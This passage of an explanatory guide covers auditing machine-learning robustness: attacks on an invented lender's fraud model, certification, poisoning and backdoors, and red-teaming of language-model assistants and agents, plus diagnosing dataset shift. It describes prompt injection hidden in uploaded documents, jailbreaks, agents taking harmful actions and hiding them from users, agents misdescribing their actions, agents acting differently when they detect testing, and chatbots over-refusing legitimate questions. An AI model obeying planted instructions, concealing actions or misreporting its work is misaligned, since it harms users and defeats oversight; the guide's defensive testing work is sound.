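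*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring these rules can inflate an attack's success rate. The researchers attacked a decision-tree model that sorts network traffic into harmless connections and several kinds of intrusion. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the model's classifications, but it entered values as high as 247,739 in fields that can hold only 0 or 1. When the researchers forced the altered records into a valid format, the share fell to 42.9%.

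Correcting records after the attack can also make a successful attack fail, so it is better to apply the rules during the search. The gradient attack that Djilani and colleagues used subtracts a penalty for every broken rule and repairs the record after each step. Their loan data had nine such rules for 28 fields. For decision trees, which have no useful gradient, they used a genetic search. It keeps a collection of altered records, combines and mutates the most promising ones, and favours those that fool the model with small changes and no broken rules.

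*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) gives examples of rules for network traffic. Packet counts had to be whole numbers, no value could be negative, and retransmitted bytes could not exceed total bytes. For the invented lender, a rule could require an applicant's monthly and yearly incomes to agree.

Attackers cannot produce every valid record. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that its successful alterations may not correspond to network traffic that anyone could send. This is less of a problem for the invented lender, because fraudsters type their answers directly into the form. But the altered application must also be worth submitting. A fraudster who asks for £200 instead of £20,000 may well be approved but would gain almost nothing, so testers should not change the loan amount.

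Another way to limit the attacker is to score each change by how hard it is to make. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) does this for fake websites, then calculates the series of changes with the lowest total score that gets each one past the detector. The lender's auditor could score a new income at zero, a forged payslip higher, and a ten-year-old bank account higher still.

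### Why a failed attack proves little

The attacks that testers run may miss changes that a better attack would find. The measured recall is therefore only an upper bound:

true worst-case recall ≤ recall under the attacks tried

When Djilani and colleagues directly attacked a random forest trained on loan data, its recall fell from 64.6% to 27.5%. Records they had altered to fool a different model, VIME, lowered it to 6.5%. An auditor who ran only the direct attack would have reported recall about four times too high. Even 6.5% is an upper bound on the model's recall under attack, because another attack might lower it further.

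Silva and colleagues found an even wider range when they ran four query-only attacks on their intrusion detector, using 1,000 records and allowing only valid formats.

| Attack | Verdicts changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order optimisation | 0% | 2 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | 9.4% | 7 minutes |
| HopSkipJump | 42.9% | 3 minutes |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 0.2 seconds |

An auditor who had tried only zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores, could have reported a perfect result. This attack probably failed because a decision-tree model's score changes in jumps, so a slight change to one input usually has no effect. A2PM, which altered numbers by at most 20% and swapped categories, defeated the same model almost immediately.

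The researchers' software also combines the results into a score out of 100. Averaged over all the attacks, the model scored 65, which the software labels "robust". With only the most effective attacks, it scored 13, or "not robust". The second score is the relevant one for security, since attackers will use whatever works. The average is also flawed because adding an ineffective attack to the test raises it.

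A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In *RAISE*, Nguyen and Do attacked their tabular models only with single-step FGSM, and on one medical dataset none of the three models lost any measurable accuracy. Djilani and colleagues used other models and data, so their results don't contradict this, but they show that a stronger attack can lower performance much further. On a dataset of web addresses, the model TabICL had a recall of 96.7%. A multi-step gradient attack reduced it to 82.9%, and adding a genetic search reduced it to 20.2%.

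One way auditors can check whether an attack was strong enough is to run it for longer. On the same web addresses, running the genetic search for 200 rounds instead of 50 more than halved the recall of both models the researchers examined, so stopping at 50 would have been too early.

Inconsistent results are another warning that an attack search is incomplete. Boundary Attack changed 9.4% of verdicts when Silva and colleagues counted any wrong verdict as a success, but 10.9% when the attack had to make the records look harmless. The first goal is easier, so the search must have missed some changes that would have worked.

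Testers should also compare the attack with random changes of the same size. In one experiment in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the attack succeeded against XGBoost in 64.7% of cases and random noise succeeded in 26.1%, so choosing the changes deliberately made a large difference. Against TabICL on another dataset, large random changes worked nearly as well as the attack, so a high success rate there mostly reflects the model's sensitivity to large changes of any kind.

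*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* points out that a model that labels everything an intrusion would seem perfectly robust. The invented lender's 3% limit on false alarms therefore has to apply under attack too.

Defences make weak tests more likely. Suppose a developer rounds every input before the model reads it. Tiny changes then have no effect, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD stalls, but the model is no harder to fool with slightly larger changes. In an adaptive attack, testers use their knowledge of the defence. Here they could calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there. Vassilev and colleagues describe one such attack that broke several defences, and a separate study whose adaptive attacks got past 13 published defences. Testing only with well-known attacks is therefore not enough. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers,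 runs the same automated attacks on every model but also welcomes results from adaptive attacks.

Suppose the invented lender's software blocks anyone who applies repeatedly from the same device. A standard test would be blocked, and the defence would appear to work. An adaptive tester would switch devices, as an organised fraudster surely would.

### Guarantees against small changes

Certification starts from the other side. Instead of looking for a change that works, it proves that no change up to a certain size can alter the verdict. The true figure then lies between the certified one and the tested one:

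certified recall ≤ true worst-case recall ≤ recall under the attacks tried

Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large models, replaces a single verdict with a vote. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the verdict that the model gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning verdict has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

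R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies around it only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a 90% majority cannot become a minority. More noise gives a larger radius for the same majority, but it also hides useful detail, so the model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

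R is the total distance that the attacker can spread across the inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If these run from 0 to 1 and R is 0.64, an attacker could change one value by 0.64 or all of them by about 0.012, which is three levels out of 255. A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels by a large amount and would usually exceed R.

The guarantee has other limits. It applies only to the vote, so a company that certifies the vote but uses the model without it has no guarantee. Testers estimate p from a sample and should use the lower confidence limit of that estimate, which still leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Some inputs produce no clear majority and get no useful radius. A certified verdict can also be incorrect, so an auditor should count only the cases that are both certified and correct.

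Smoothing would do little for the invented lender. Suppose one unit of the model's income input equals £20,000. A radius of 0.64 then covers a change of £12,800, but a fraudster can add £40,000. A change of occupation from "student" to "dentist" has no natural distance. Formal verification, which uses logic to prove how a network will behave, doesn't need noise, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks.

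### Poisoned training data

These tests all concern attackers who alter the input to a trained model. The auditor needs a separate test for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker alters the training data.

Some poisoning damages a model's overall performance, and developers usually notice the drop in accuracy or recall. Poisoning that targets a few chosen cases is much harder to detect. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs containing a trigger, such as a particular employer's name.

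The group that repays small loans for a year before committing fraud would also be poisoning the invented lender's data. Its members don't have to falsify any records, because the lender correctly marks their loans as repaid. An auditor could simulate this by adding 100 such loans to a copy of the training data, then 500 and 2,000. Each time, the auditor would retrain the model and measure its recall on frauds that resemble these loans. The auditor should also find out who can add or change training records, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

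The damage varies greatly between attack methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one poisoning attack lowered XGBoost's average score on 49 datasets from 0.828 to 0.782, and another lowered it only to 0.819. A lender worried about a targeted attack can't rely on either figure, because such an attack can leave the average almost unchanged.

### Attacking the invented lender's model

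In the invented lender's threat model, a fraudster can alter three self-reported fields (income, occupation and years in the current job) and submit ten applications. The testers work on a copy of the system, so the attacks don't affect real loans. Of the 200 confirmed frauds in the shift test, they attack only with the 148 that the model caught, because the other 52 already get through unaltered.

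For each of the 148, the testers submit up to ten altered versions and learn only whether the application passes. They choose the versions with the help of substitute models and the investigators' list of tricks, and they leave the threshold unchanged. In the end, 37 of the frauds escape:

attack success rate = 37 ÷ 148 = 25%

recall under attack = (148 − 37) ÷ 200 = 111 ÷ 200 = 55.5%

The lender claimed a recall of at least 80%. At 55.5%, the model would miss more than 220 frauds in a month with 500, compared with 130 if nobody adapts. The 95% Wilson interval for recall under attack runs from 48.6% to 62.2%. This interval covers only sampling error, so a better attack could push recall below it.

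The success rate depends on whether the testers count frauds or attempts. They made between 1,147 and 1,480 attempts, depending on how early the successful ones came, so the rate per attempt is about 3%. A lender could truthfully publish that figure and make the model seem far more secure than it is. The auditor should report the rate per fraud, state the number of tries allowed, and show how many frauds had escaped detection after one, three and ten tries.

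The recall of 55.5% also applies only if every fraudster adapts. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, treat the frequency of attacks as a separate quantity when they estimate the cost to a company. If only a fifth of the lender's fraudsters altered their applications in this way, recall would be 74% − 0.2 × 18.5 points, or about 70%. Nobody knows the real share, and some of the 52 frauds that passed unaltered may come from people who had already learned what to write.

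With only three fields to alter, the auditor can also find the exact worst case. If the lender's model consists of decision trees, its score changes only when an answer crosses one of the cut-off points in the trees, so the auditor needs to test only one income from each band between cut-offs. With 50 income bands, 12 occupations and 40 bands for years in the job, there are 24,000 combinations for each fraud, or about 3.6 million scores for all 148, which a computer could calculate in minutes.

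If the model flags a fraud in all 24,000 versions, no change to these three fields can get the fraud through, however many tries the fraudster has. If the model flagged a fraud in all ten tries but would pass some other version, it caught the fraud only because the testers ran out of attempts. Before relying on a limit of ten applications, the lender would need to know how many of the remaining 111 frauds would pass in some untried version.

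## Attack tests on language-model applications and agents

An auditor can check all 24,000 combinations of three fields on a loan application, but nobody can list every message a customer might type into a chatbot. Applications built on language models accept almost any text, and many also accept images and files. They answer in free text, so someone has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. The same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, because the model's output is partly random.

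Agents are language-model applications that use tools, for example to send emails, run programs or change records. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm before anyone reads its answer.

Most companies that deploy these applications rent a model from a supplier and add their own instructions, documents and filters. The auditor has to test the combination that people use. The supplier may update the model without telling anyone, so testers should record the date of every test and, if they can find it, the model version. Holistic AI advises clients to treat an updated model as a new one.

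### Four kinds of test

Suppose the invented lender gives its fraud investigators a language-model assistant that answers questions about the lender's rulebook, reads the documents that applicants upload, and can mark an application as checked. The auditor would need to run four kinds of test.

| Test | What the testers supply | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Questions that the rulebook answers | The assistant misstates a rule |
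| Questions outside its material | Questions about lending that the rulebook doesn't cover | It invents a rule |
| Attempts to break its rules | Forbidden requests from a user | It reveals another customer's data |
| Prompt injection | Documents containing hidden instructions | It marks a fraudulent application as checked |

Ordinary questions provide a baseline and reveal false refusals, in which the assistant declines a legitimate request. The robustness claim needs a limit on false refusals, like the fraud model's limit on false alarms, because an assistant that refused everything would resist every attack.

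Auditors can test for dataset shift by asking questions outside the rulebook, because users will ask about things the developers didn't plan for. The assistant should answer many of these questions by saying it doesn't know.

Testers play a malicious user when they try to make the assistant break its rules, which is often called jailbreaking. In prompt injection, the user may be an honest investigator, while the attacker is an applicant who never talks to the assistant but hides instructions in a payslip. Testers therefore have to identify every source that outsiders can write to, such as uploaded documents, emails and web pages, and plant instructions in each one. They should also define success as a specific action by the assistant, since an assistant that repeats odd text from a payslip hasn't necessarily obeyed it.

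### Human and automated attackers

Red-teamers can work from a fixed list of attack prompts, have a program generate new ones, or write their own. Holistic AI's platform combines a fixed list with generated prompts on topics the client chooses, and reports the share of responses its grader rates as safe. A fixed list lets an auditor compare two versions of a system on identical prompts, but the supplier may have trained the model to resist those prompts and few others.

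Testing an agent against only a fixed list of attacks can miss much more effective ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on others that they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. That model is now obsolete, but newer agents also need testing with attacks adapted to them.

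People are particularly useful for finding weaknesses that nobody thought to list. At a red-teaming event described by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2026), it took 58 techniques and more than an hour to get a model to reveal protected information in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is only one comparison, but testing in English alone would have made the system seem much more secure than it was.

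Automated testing can cover more cases than manual testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests of the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. One firm ran automated attacks across six areas of content safety, while another simulated ordinary travellers asking varied questions. The simulated travellers could reveal invented answers and refusals of legitimate questions that attack prompts alone would miss.

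Results also depend heavily on the underlying model and the product built on it. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), an independent Canadian audit, tested chatbots in English and French, and its tests included 420 multi-step attacks. The rate of harmful responses ranged from under 2% for the most resistant system, a developer offering, to about two-thirds for the most permissive consumer product.

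Safety filters can block an auditor's test prompts. Google and three Singaporean agencies spent about four months in 2025 trying out agents that operate a computer, according to CSA's *AI Agents*. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the model's default content filters blocked some test prompts early on. An auditor may need the supplier to switch such filters off, but should then repeat the tests with them on, because customers will use the system that way.

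### Grading the answers

A program can reliably check whether an agent sent an email or changed a record, but free text is harder to grade. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers usually have another language model grade most answers against written criteria, and people grade a sample to estimate how often the grading model is wrong.

How often a grader agrees with human reviewers depends on the task. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the grader checked whether each answer matched a summary of the expected unsafe answer. It agreed with one human annotator on 96 of 100 examples and with another on 95. In *DailySafe* (2026), the grader, Claude Opus 5.5, matched manual safety judgments on 269 of 300 conversations (90%). The reviewers examined each disagreement, which may have raised that figure if they sometimes changed their minds.

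Judging an agent's conduct is more difficult. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether agents had stayed within their authority and safety limits, and it matched individual human labels only 78% of the time. But pairs of people who labelled the same case agreed only 80% of the time, so some of the disagreement arose because the limits were open to interpretation. When both people agreed, the model contradicted them in 15% of cases. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), model graders are consistently unreliable on questions that require specialist knowledge, so testers need a way to send these to an expert.

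Even high agreement can produce a badly wrong success rate, because most attacks fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The grader recognises 18 of them, but also marks 49 of the 980 failures (5%) as successes. It is right in 95% of cases, yet it reports 67 successes, or 6.7% instead of 2%. If the auditor knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the result:

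true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of real successes recognised − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If the auditor had estimated that rate at 6%, the answer would have been 0.8%. It is safer to have people check all 67 reported successes, and a sample of the reported failures for successes the grader missed.

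The grader in *RAG-Safety-Bench* returned no label for 5% of 6,920 answers, and the researchers counted these as not matching the unsafe answer. This can lower the number of matches but not raise it, so an auditor should report ungraded answers separately.

For agents, graders also need a record of each step. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart jointly tested three agents and found that they often completed a task but looked up data they didn't need or sent data to the wrong person (Singapore AISI, 2026). Some agents also described their actions inaccurately. UK AISI likewise concluded from an international exercise that an agent's steps are as important to assess as the outcome.

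### The Verify AI audit of a road-safety chatbot

Outside firms tried many of these methods on working applications in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The non-profit AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and most testers used only a few hundred cases. Testers used language models as graders for 13 or 14 of the applications (the report's text and table give different counts).

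One of the largest tests was of a chatbot that gives driving advice on a multinational insurer's website. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, which doesn't name the insurer, anyone can use the chatbot without logging in. Software finds passages relevant to the user's question in a public document of about 200 pages, and a language model writes an answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation). The chatbot accepts questions of up to 300 characters and stops answering after ten in a row.

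The insurer worried mainly that bad advice from the chatbot would damage its reputation. The testing firm, Verify AI, translated this concern into measurable risks, including invented facts, false refusals, inconsistent answers, harmful or biased content, and successful manipulation. Verify AI could see only the chatbot's final answers. The insurer didn't tell it which model the chatbot used, how the filters worked, or which passages the software retrieved for each question.

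In the baseline stage, which used 10,000 questions, Verify AI cut the document into passages of different lengths and had a language model write questions about them. A model grader checked whether each answer agreed with the document, and simple text-matching software checked the citation. Many of the apparent errors were refusals, and Verify AI found the refusal rate concerning. Counting refusals separately was important because a chatbot's refusal to explain a speed limit is unhelpful but less dangerous than an invented limit, which could cause an accident.

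The stress stage used 100,000 questions about safe driving that the document might not answer. Verify AI drew them from other documents and language models' general knowledge, writing some by hand and generating others automatically. It applied the same measures as before and sorted the failures by type of risk, such as fairness or security.

For the red-team stage, Verify AI trained several substitute language models on the chatbot's observed behaviour. It used them to develop the attacks most likely to work on the real chatbot, and sent 50,000 adversarial queries in all. If the limit of ten questions per conversation applied during the tests, this took at least 5,000 conversations. Such a limit won't stop an attacker who can start another conversation.

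These stages add up to 160,000 queries, although the case study elsewhere mentions several hundred thousand. Verify AI still spent only about 38 hours on the work, and the insurer's technical team spent about eight. The commercial language models cost less than £1,000.

Because Verify AI relied on model graders for nearly everything, it compared them with human annotators and favoured the most consistent ones. It also used a statistical method that it says provides formal proofs that its evaluation was correct. Such a proof can limit the error from sampling and grading, but it can't cover untried attacks.

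Verify AI reports that the chatbot often invented facts and that overly strict filters blocked reasonable safety questions. The case study gives no figures for accuracy, refusals or successful attacks and lists no fixes, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot was good enough to use or whether the insurer changed anything. The pilot's organisers had chosen not to ask for test results. Loosening the filters might reduce the refusals, but it may let more attacks through, so the insurer would then have to repeat the red-team tests.

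The firm also struggled to explain the failures. Without seeing the retrieved passages, it couldn't easily tell whether the software had found the wrong passage or the model had misused the right one. Another test in the pilot avoided this problem by checking each step separately. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm SoftServe compared the facts the application extracted with an expert's list, then checked the recommendation against the decision rules in the medical guideline. If the facts were right but the recommendation was wrong, the fault had to be in the later step.

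### Testing in four forms of language

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Test results remain confidential to the company and its tester under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), so the sandbox's case studies also contain few figures, though some describe individual failures.

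AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* covers an assistant that answers insurance and benefits questions for employees of KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank. The testing firm Vulcan made 1,276 test cases by combining 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters).

Attacks in Thai succeeded about two percentage points more often than attacks in English. With only 319 cases in each form of language, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the case study acknowledges that the sample was small. Attacks in Latin-letter Thai succeeded less often, but only because the assistant didn't fully understand them. Vulcan had checked beforehand that the assistant could handle all four forms at a basic level, but this check evidently wasn't demanding enough. A better comparison would pair each attack with a harmless request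 of similar difficulty in the same form of language.

The assistant resisted attacks on well-known sensitive subjects, such as Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, but showed bias against people from rural areas. It also named shares to buy in response to one Thai prompt, although it was supposed to avoid financial advice.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Vulcan ran identical attacks in several separate sessions because an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

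1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring, but it gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every attempt fails. If the true rate were 3%, the probability that all 100 attempts would fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 100 failed attempts, an auditor can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes. The Wilson interval's upper limit for 100 failed attempts is higher, at 3.7%, mainly because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.

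Catching a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A guest essay by a co-founder of Guardrails AI in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of catching the failure.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of real attacks. CAISI tried to make its agents carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%, whereas the formula predicts nearly 100%. Success rates differed widely between tasks, and trying again helps little if the model reliably refuses a particular request. In the extreme case, if an attack always worked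 on 57% of tasks and never on the rest, 25 attempts would do no better than one.

Human attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from each failure and their hundredth attempt may be much cleverer than their first. If testers try 100 rewordings of the same idea, all 100 may fail for the same reason, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than 100 failures of different methods. An auditor should therefore vary the methods and report results for each task after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

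### How often prompt injection succeeds against agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios over about three weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and the US government's CAISI helped with the analysis. The agents used tools such as email, worked on software, or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker could write part of one item that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page.

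To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. For example, an agent sorting emails might mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model grader scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The reply had to score above 7. The researchers chose this threshold based on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this one.

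Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, but attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini ran with step-by-step reasoning on and most of the other models ran without it. Suppliers have since released newer models.

The success rate here also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then choose whether to submit the attempt for grading. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded.

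Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded more often with the same information. Successes also accumulated at a steady rate until the end, so participants hadn't run out of attacks that worked. The test excluded attackers who adapt over several turns.

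Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and AI companies helped sponsor the competition, so it wasn't fully independent of the suppliers. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or target a particular company.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that many of the attacks worked on more than one model. Attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An auditor with limited access to a client's agent could therefore develop attacks on a robust public model before trying them on the agent.

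Attacks succeeded more often in an earlier, larger competition. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. In a rerun of selected attacks, most models broke nearly every targeted rule within ten queries. The two competitions used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the lower rates in 2026 don't prove that agents have become safer.

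Agents may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Singapore AISI saw signs of this in its joint exercise, in which none of the three agents was fully correct and safe in every scenario. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an OpenAI researcher warns that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools to make the simulation harder to recognise. For the invented lender's assistant, testers could hide instructions in altered copies of real payslips and mix these with ordinary ones. They could then run them all through a full copy of the lender's system, in which marking an application as checked has no real effect.

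## Tracing a shift failure to its cause and choosing the repair

The invented lender's fraud model caught 82% of frauds at release and now catches 74%, below the 80% the lender claimed. Its developers will probably suggest retraining the model on recent data, but whether that would help depends on why recall fell.

For the music-service model that Leest and colleagues tested, the right repair depends on why recorded listening fell. If customers really are listening less, more of them will cancel, and the model may need retraining. If a database fault has wrongly recorded zero activity, the service should repair the fault instead. A model retrained on the faulty records would learn that customers with no recorded activity often stay, and its predictions would go wrong again once someone fixed the fault.

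An auditor has five main causes to consider, each with its own usual repair.

| Cause | Example for the invented lender | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Credit records arrive late, and the software enters zeros | Fix the feed |
| Changed mix of inputs | More applicants have short credit histories | Reweight the old training data, or label more of the new cases |
| Changed frequency of outcomes | The share of fraudulent applications doubles | Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold |
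| Changed relation between input and outcome | Fraudsters start to imitate safe applicants | Retrain on recent labels, or add a missing variable |
| Misleading pattern | The model distrusts applications made at night, because one gang worked at night | Remove the pattern from the training data |

### Checking the measurement and the data feed

Recall can appear to fall even when the model hasn't changed. As with Epic's sepsis model, part of the gap may come from different definitions, so the auditor should recalculate both recall figures with the same definition of fraud and the same waiting period for missed frauds to come to light.

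Chance is another possible explanation. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) sets out a step-by-step diagnosis for credit-risk models that begins by ruling out chance. The analyst draws many random samples with replacement from the old and new data and recalculates the change in performance each time. The diagnosis continues only if the whole 95% interval for the change is worse than a preset limit. The invented lender's result is firm enough to investigate because the interval for its current recall (67.5% to 79.6%) lies entirely below 80%.

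The auditor then looks for faults in the data feed by comparing the values the model received for a sample of applications with the original forms and credit records. Logs can show when a supplier changed a format or a join between two tables failed.

An obvious fault can do little harm. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns might barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important input could do serious damage. An auditor can measure a fault's effect by reproducing it on old cases with known answers. If deleting the same credit records from the release data lowered recall from 82% to 75%, the fault would account for most of the fall. If recall dropped only to 81.5%, fixing the feed would help the lender very little.

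The result also depends on who is applying, since a missing credit record matters less for someone who had almost no credit history. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the fault and the change in population together. In their experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, this generally improved estimates of current performance and of the gain from a repair.

If the auditor checks the hypothetical lender's definitions, logs and a sample of its records and finds no fault, the cause must lie in the applications or in what the model learned from them.

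### Ruling out a change in frequency

If fraud became more common but frauds looked the same, the model would score them as before. It would still catch 82% of them and flag 3% of legitimate applications. With 1,000 frauds a month instead of 500, it would catch 820 and raise 1,470 false alarms, so 36% of flagged applications would be fraudulent instead of 22%. Recall would stay the same, so a change in frequency alone cannot explain the invented lender's problem.

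It can cause trouble for systems whose users rely on the probabilities themselves. Such systems need recalibration, which adjusts the scores to the new frequency. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

corrected odds = old odds × (new odds of the outcome ÷ old odds of the outcome)

In the earlier flu example, 12 of the 71 July patients with fever and a cough had flu, which gives odds of 12 ÷ 59, or about 0.20. Between July and January, the odds of flu among all patients rose from 20 ÷ 980 to 200 ÷ 800, a factor of 12.25. Multiplying the July odds by this factor gives corrected odds of about 2.5, or a probability of 71%, which matches the flu rate among January patients with the same symptoms.

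The auditor can estimate a new frequency before the labels arrive, with the same formula that corrects a grading model's errors:

share of frauds = (share of applications flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the lender's model flagged 4.58% of applications, the estimate would be (4.58% − 3%) ÷ (82% − 3%) = 2%.

Both calculations fail if frauds have started to look different. If recall drops to 74%, the invented lender's model flags about 3.71% of applications, and the formula gives a fraud rate of 0.9%. The lender would conclude that fraud had fallen by a tenth, when the model was missing more of it.

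### Separating the mix from the fraud patterns

The auditor next estimates how much recall would have fallen if only the mix of applicants had changed, by reweighting the old applications to match the new mix and recalculating recall. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two groups, by length of credit history, and 1% of each group's applications are fraudulent in both periods. The mix of frauds then matches the mix of applicants in each period. For simplicity, suppose also that the same threshold flags 3% of legitimate applications throughout.

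| Credit history | Share of frauds at release | Share of frauds now | Recall at release | Recall now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Short | 20% | 40% | 70% | 57.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 82% | 74% |

Each old case from the short-history group gets a weight of 2 (40 ÷ 20), and each from the long-history group gets 0.75 (60 ÷ 80). The reweighted recall is

60% × 85% + 40% × 70% = 79%

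The change in mix therefore explains three of the eight points lost, from 82% to 79%. The other five, from 79% to 74%, come from changed fraud patterns, which have reduced the share of frauds the model catches in the short-history group since release.

A real model has far more than two groups, so the auditor would train a domain classifier to tell old applications from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an old application a probability c of being new, that application's weight is c ÷ (1 − c). For example, a probability of two-thirds gives a weight of 2.

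The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the auditor had reweighted the new frauds to the old mix, recall would have been 80% × 85% + 20% × 57.5% = 79.5%. Changed fraud patterns would then account for 2.5 points and the mix for 5.5. The two answers differ because the short-history group became both larger and harder to screen. The split of three and five is more useful for choosing a repair, because the five points estimate how much recall the lender would regain with its present applicants if the model handled the new frauds as well as it handled the old ones.

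Sampling error also means that current recall could be as high as 79.6%, in which case the change in mix could explain the whole drop. The auditor should look for other evidence, such as details of the frauds themselves. The sample of 200 frauds includes 80 by applicants with short histories, and the model missed 34 of those. If investigators find that many of the 34 used a trick absent from the old records, the case for changed fraud patterns becomes much stronger.

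The method also assumes that the recorded inputs capture every relevant change in the mix. With only two groups, a change within one of them would look like a change in fraud patterns. The same would happen if applicants had changed in a way that the form doesn't record.

### When old and new data barely overlap

Reweighting works only if the old data contain enough cases like the new ones. A rough check is the effective number of cases:

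effective number = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

With 500 old frauds, the weights in the example give an effective number of 500² ÷ 625 = 400 cases, so reweighting loses the equivalent of 100 cases. If the short-history group had instead supplied only 1% of the old frauds and 20% of current ones, its five old cases would each get a weight of 20, and the effective number would fall to about 108. The auditor would be judging a fifth of current frauds from five examples. If the old data contained no such cases, reweighting could not provide an estimate for them.

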